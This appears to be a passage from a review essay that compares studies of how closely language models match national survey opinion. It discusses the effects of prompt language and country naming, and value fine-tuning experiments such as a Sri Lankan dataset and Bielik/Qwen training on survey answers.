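Negru and colleagues found that a Qwen model came closest to Chinese values, while Czolgowski and Iyasele found that another was furthest from them. The first team tested a model with 72 billion parameters on questions about work, politics and social policy. The second tested one with 4 billion, compressed to fit on a single processor, on questions about God. Neither result therefore describes Qwen models in general.

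The choice of models matters in the same way. With two models per country, replacing Qwen with another model like DeepSeek might have removed most of the Chinese pattern. A study with five models per country depends less on any one model.

The most important difference is what the researchers compared the models with. Negru and colleagues mainly tested whether two groups of models differed in the same direction as two populations. The other studies measured how far each model was from a population. Both findings can be true at once. Suppose Americans score 40 and Chinese people 80 on acceptance of unequal power, while American models score 20 and Chinese models 25. The models differ in the same direction as the populations, but both groups of models are much closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

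Origin may affect what a model mentions more than what it values. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models write short texts about people eating, reading or listening to music, and identified the dishes, books and songs in them. They found that models aligned more closely with their regions of origin. Origin also strongly affects Chinese political answers, which general value questionnaires cover poorly.

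### Origin, prompt language and naming the country

Liu, Kaneko and Chu measured how closely eight models matched Chinese opinion. When asked in English without a country being named, three Chinese models averaged 0.813 and four American ones 0.814, so origin made almost no difference. Asking in Chinese raised the average of all eight models by 0.024, telling them in English to answer as a Chinese person raised it by 0.023, and doing both raised it by 0.047. Adding five examples of real Chinese survey results increased the total gain to 0.065.

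*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using 13 combinations of language and country. It used four kinds of prompt, all in the local language. One added nothing to the question, and the others stated the user's country, told the model to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to those of real respondents than a plain English question did. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

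| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Answer as a local person | Predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the prompt language barely brought the models closer to local opinion, and it moved Qwen further away. Liu, Kaneko and Chu's result may differ because they asked for percentages, and a model may respond to such a question in Chinese by estimating Chinese public opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues' language-only prompt asked for a single answer, which is less likely to produce such an estimate. Most of the models that Rystrøm and colleagues tested also kept their American lean when prompted in Dutch.

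Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found that naming a country improved the match more than using its language. They found that doing both worked no better than naming the country in English, whereas Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that the two gains added up. The evidence is therefore stronger for naming the country than for combining this with the local language.

Negru and colleagues report that most of their models' scores did not change significantly between English and Chinese, but this is weak evidence that the values are stable. GPT's score for indulgence changed by 0.32 between languages, slightly more than the average difference between an American and a Chinese model, but the change was not statistically significant. Each dimension had between 24 and 116 statements, so the test could easily miss changes of this size. The researchers also translated the statements with Google Translate, and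 no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

Earlier studies had suggested that the prompt could matter more than a model's developer. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but that a simple change of prompt could reproduce real cultural differences. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that values differed more between sizes of the same model than between model families.

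Much of the gain from naming a country may come from a model's knowledge of that country. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, prediction worked best for three of the four models. A model can predict Moroccans' answers without changing its own advice. The gains were largest on well-known differences, such as religion and gender roles. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

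In ordinary use, someone in Morocco may mention where they live but is unlikely to ask a model to predict a survey answer. Of the four prompts, the one stating the user's country is closest to this situation, and it improved the match by at most 0.038. Even when Agarwal and colleagues told models to answer as an average Indian, the results barely changed. So a national model with suitable default values could be useful even where a foreign model does well with careful instructions.

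### Training on survey-based values in Sri Lanka

A developer can also train directly on examples of a population's values, and their content may matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an earlier experiment by Jinnai, in which a model tuned on English examples of Japanese moral norms did better than one tuned on Japanese-language examples of Western norms.

Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tried this for Sri Lanka in *LKValues*. They surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed. They then had GPT-5 Mini match news articles to these values and turn them into about 150,000 examples, each with a situation, a value and a short explanation of how the situation supported the value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. An American model wrote the examples, as in several of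 the national projects, but a local survey determined which values they taught.

The team trained four versions of three base models, one in full and three with LoRA, on 120,000 of these examples and 50,000 general ones in Sinhala. They then tested the models on 1,000 new questions. Each question had two statements, and the model had to decide whether one, both or neither was justifiable. All figures are percentages before and after training.

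| Model | Correct, both languages | Correct, Sinhala | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all parameters | 61.0 → 86.3 | 49.1 → 80.1 | 18.2 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 61.0 → 79.0 | 49.1 → 84.1 | 18.2 → 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 64.5 → 73.6 | 56.3 → 73.5 | 13.8 → 1.2 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 73.4 → 56.9 | 65.5 → 40.8 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Part of the improvement came from giving answers in the required form. When unusable answers are excluded, the larger Qwen model was right about 75 per cent of the time both before and after training, so its judgement did not measurably improve. The smaller one still improved, from about 75 to 86 per cent, when the team trained all its parameters. Aya got worse, although it did best on English explanations like those in its training data. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that learning to write such explanations did not prepare it to choose between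 statements.

The gains for the smaller Qwen model carried over to new questions, but these covered the same 40 values as the training examples. The study did not test whether the model also moved closer to Sri Lankan opinion on other subjects. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 95.3 per cent without this training. Many of the values, such as determination, health and generosity, are common far beyond Sri Lanka, and telling the models to apply Sri Lankan values made little difference. The test may therefore measure general moral judgement and Sinhala ability more than anything specific to the country.

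The training method also removes disagreement. If 51 per cent of respondents endorsed a value, every example supports it, just as if 95 per cent had. The survey sample was small and self-selected, and the team has not yet produced training or test material in Tamil.

### Training on some survey questions and testing on another

Czolgowski and Iyasele provide a stricter test of whether value training carries over to new subjects. For each of two models, Bielik and Qwen3-4B, they chose the five groups of people whose answers on the importance of God the model had matched worst. These groups were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. The researchers then trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to survey questions about politics, the economy, social norms and family, leaving out everything about religion. The training used 1,000 to 1,200 examples per model and took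 less than 15 minutes.

On the question about God, Bielik moved closer to all five of its groups, and its distance from them fell by an average of 16.8 per cent. Qwen moved further from four of its five groups, and its distance rose by 13.9 per cent. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have been too small to learn the pattern, but it also started further from its groups and had been trained differently beforehand.

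The results for groups outside the training data make it doubtful that Bielik learned something general about how the Americans it was trained on answer surveys, as the researchers conclude. Bielik moved closer to 20 of the 23 Slovak groups and further from 20 of the 23 Chinese groups. Its average distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50.2 per cent. Of the 12 other American groups, six became better matches and six became worse. Before training, Bielik's five worst matches were all American groups, and afterwards they were all groups of older Chinese people.

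A simpler explanation is that training made Bielik give higher numbers for almost everyone. This would bring it closer to many Americans and Slovaks, who tend to rate God as important, and further from Chinese people, who don't. Qwen also moved towards higher numbers, even though it had trained on Chinese people's answers. It ended up matching Americans better and Chinese people worse, which is hard to explain if the training had taught it Chinese values.

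Researchers cannot tell from a single test question whether Bielik's values changed or it picked up a general habit of choosing high numbers. They could repeat the experiment with several questions it was not trained on, including some on which Americans usually choose low numbers, and reverse the scale for half of the trials. If Bielik moved closer to both high and low American answers without applying the same shift to Chinese people, the case that it had learned American values would be much stronger.
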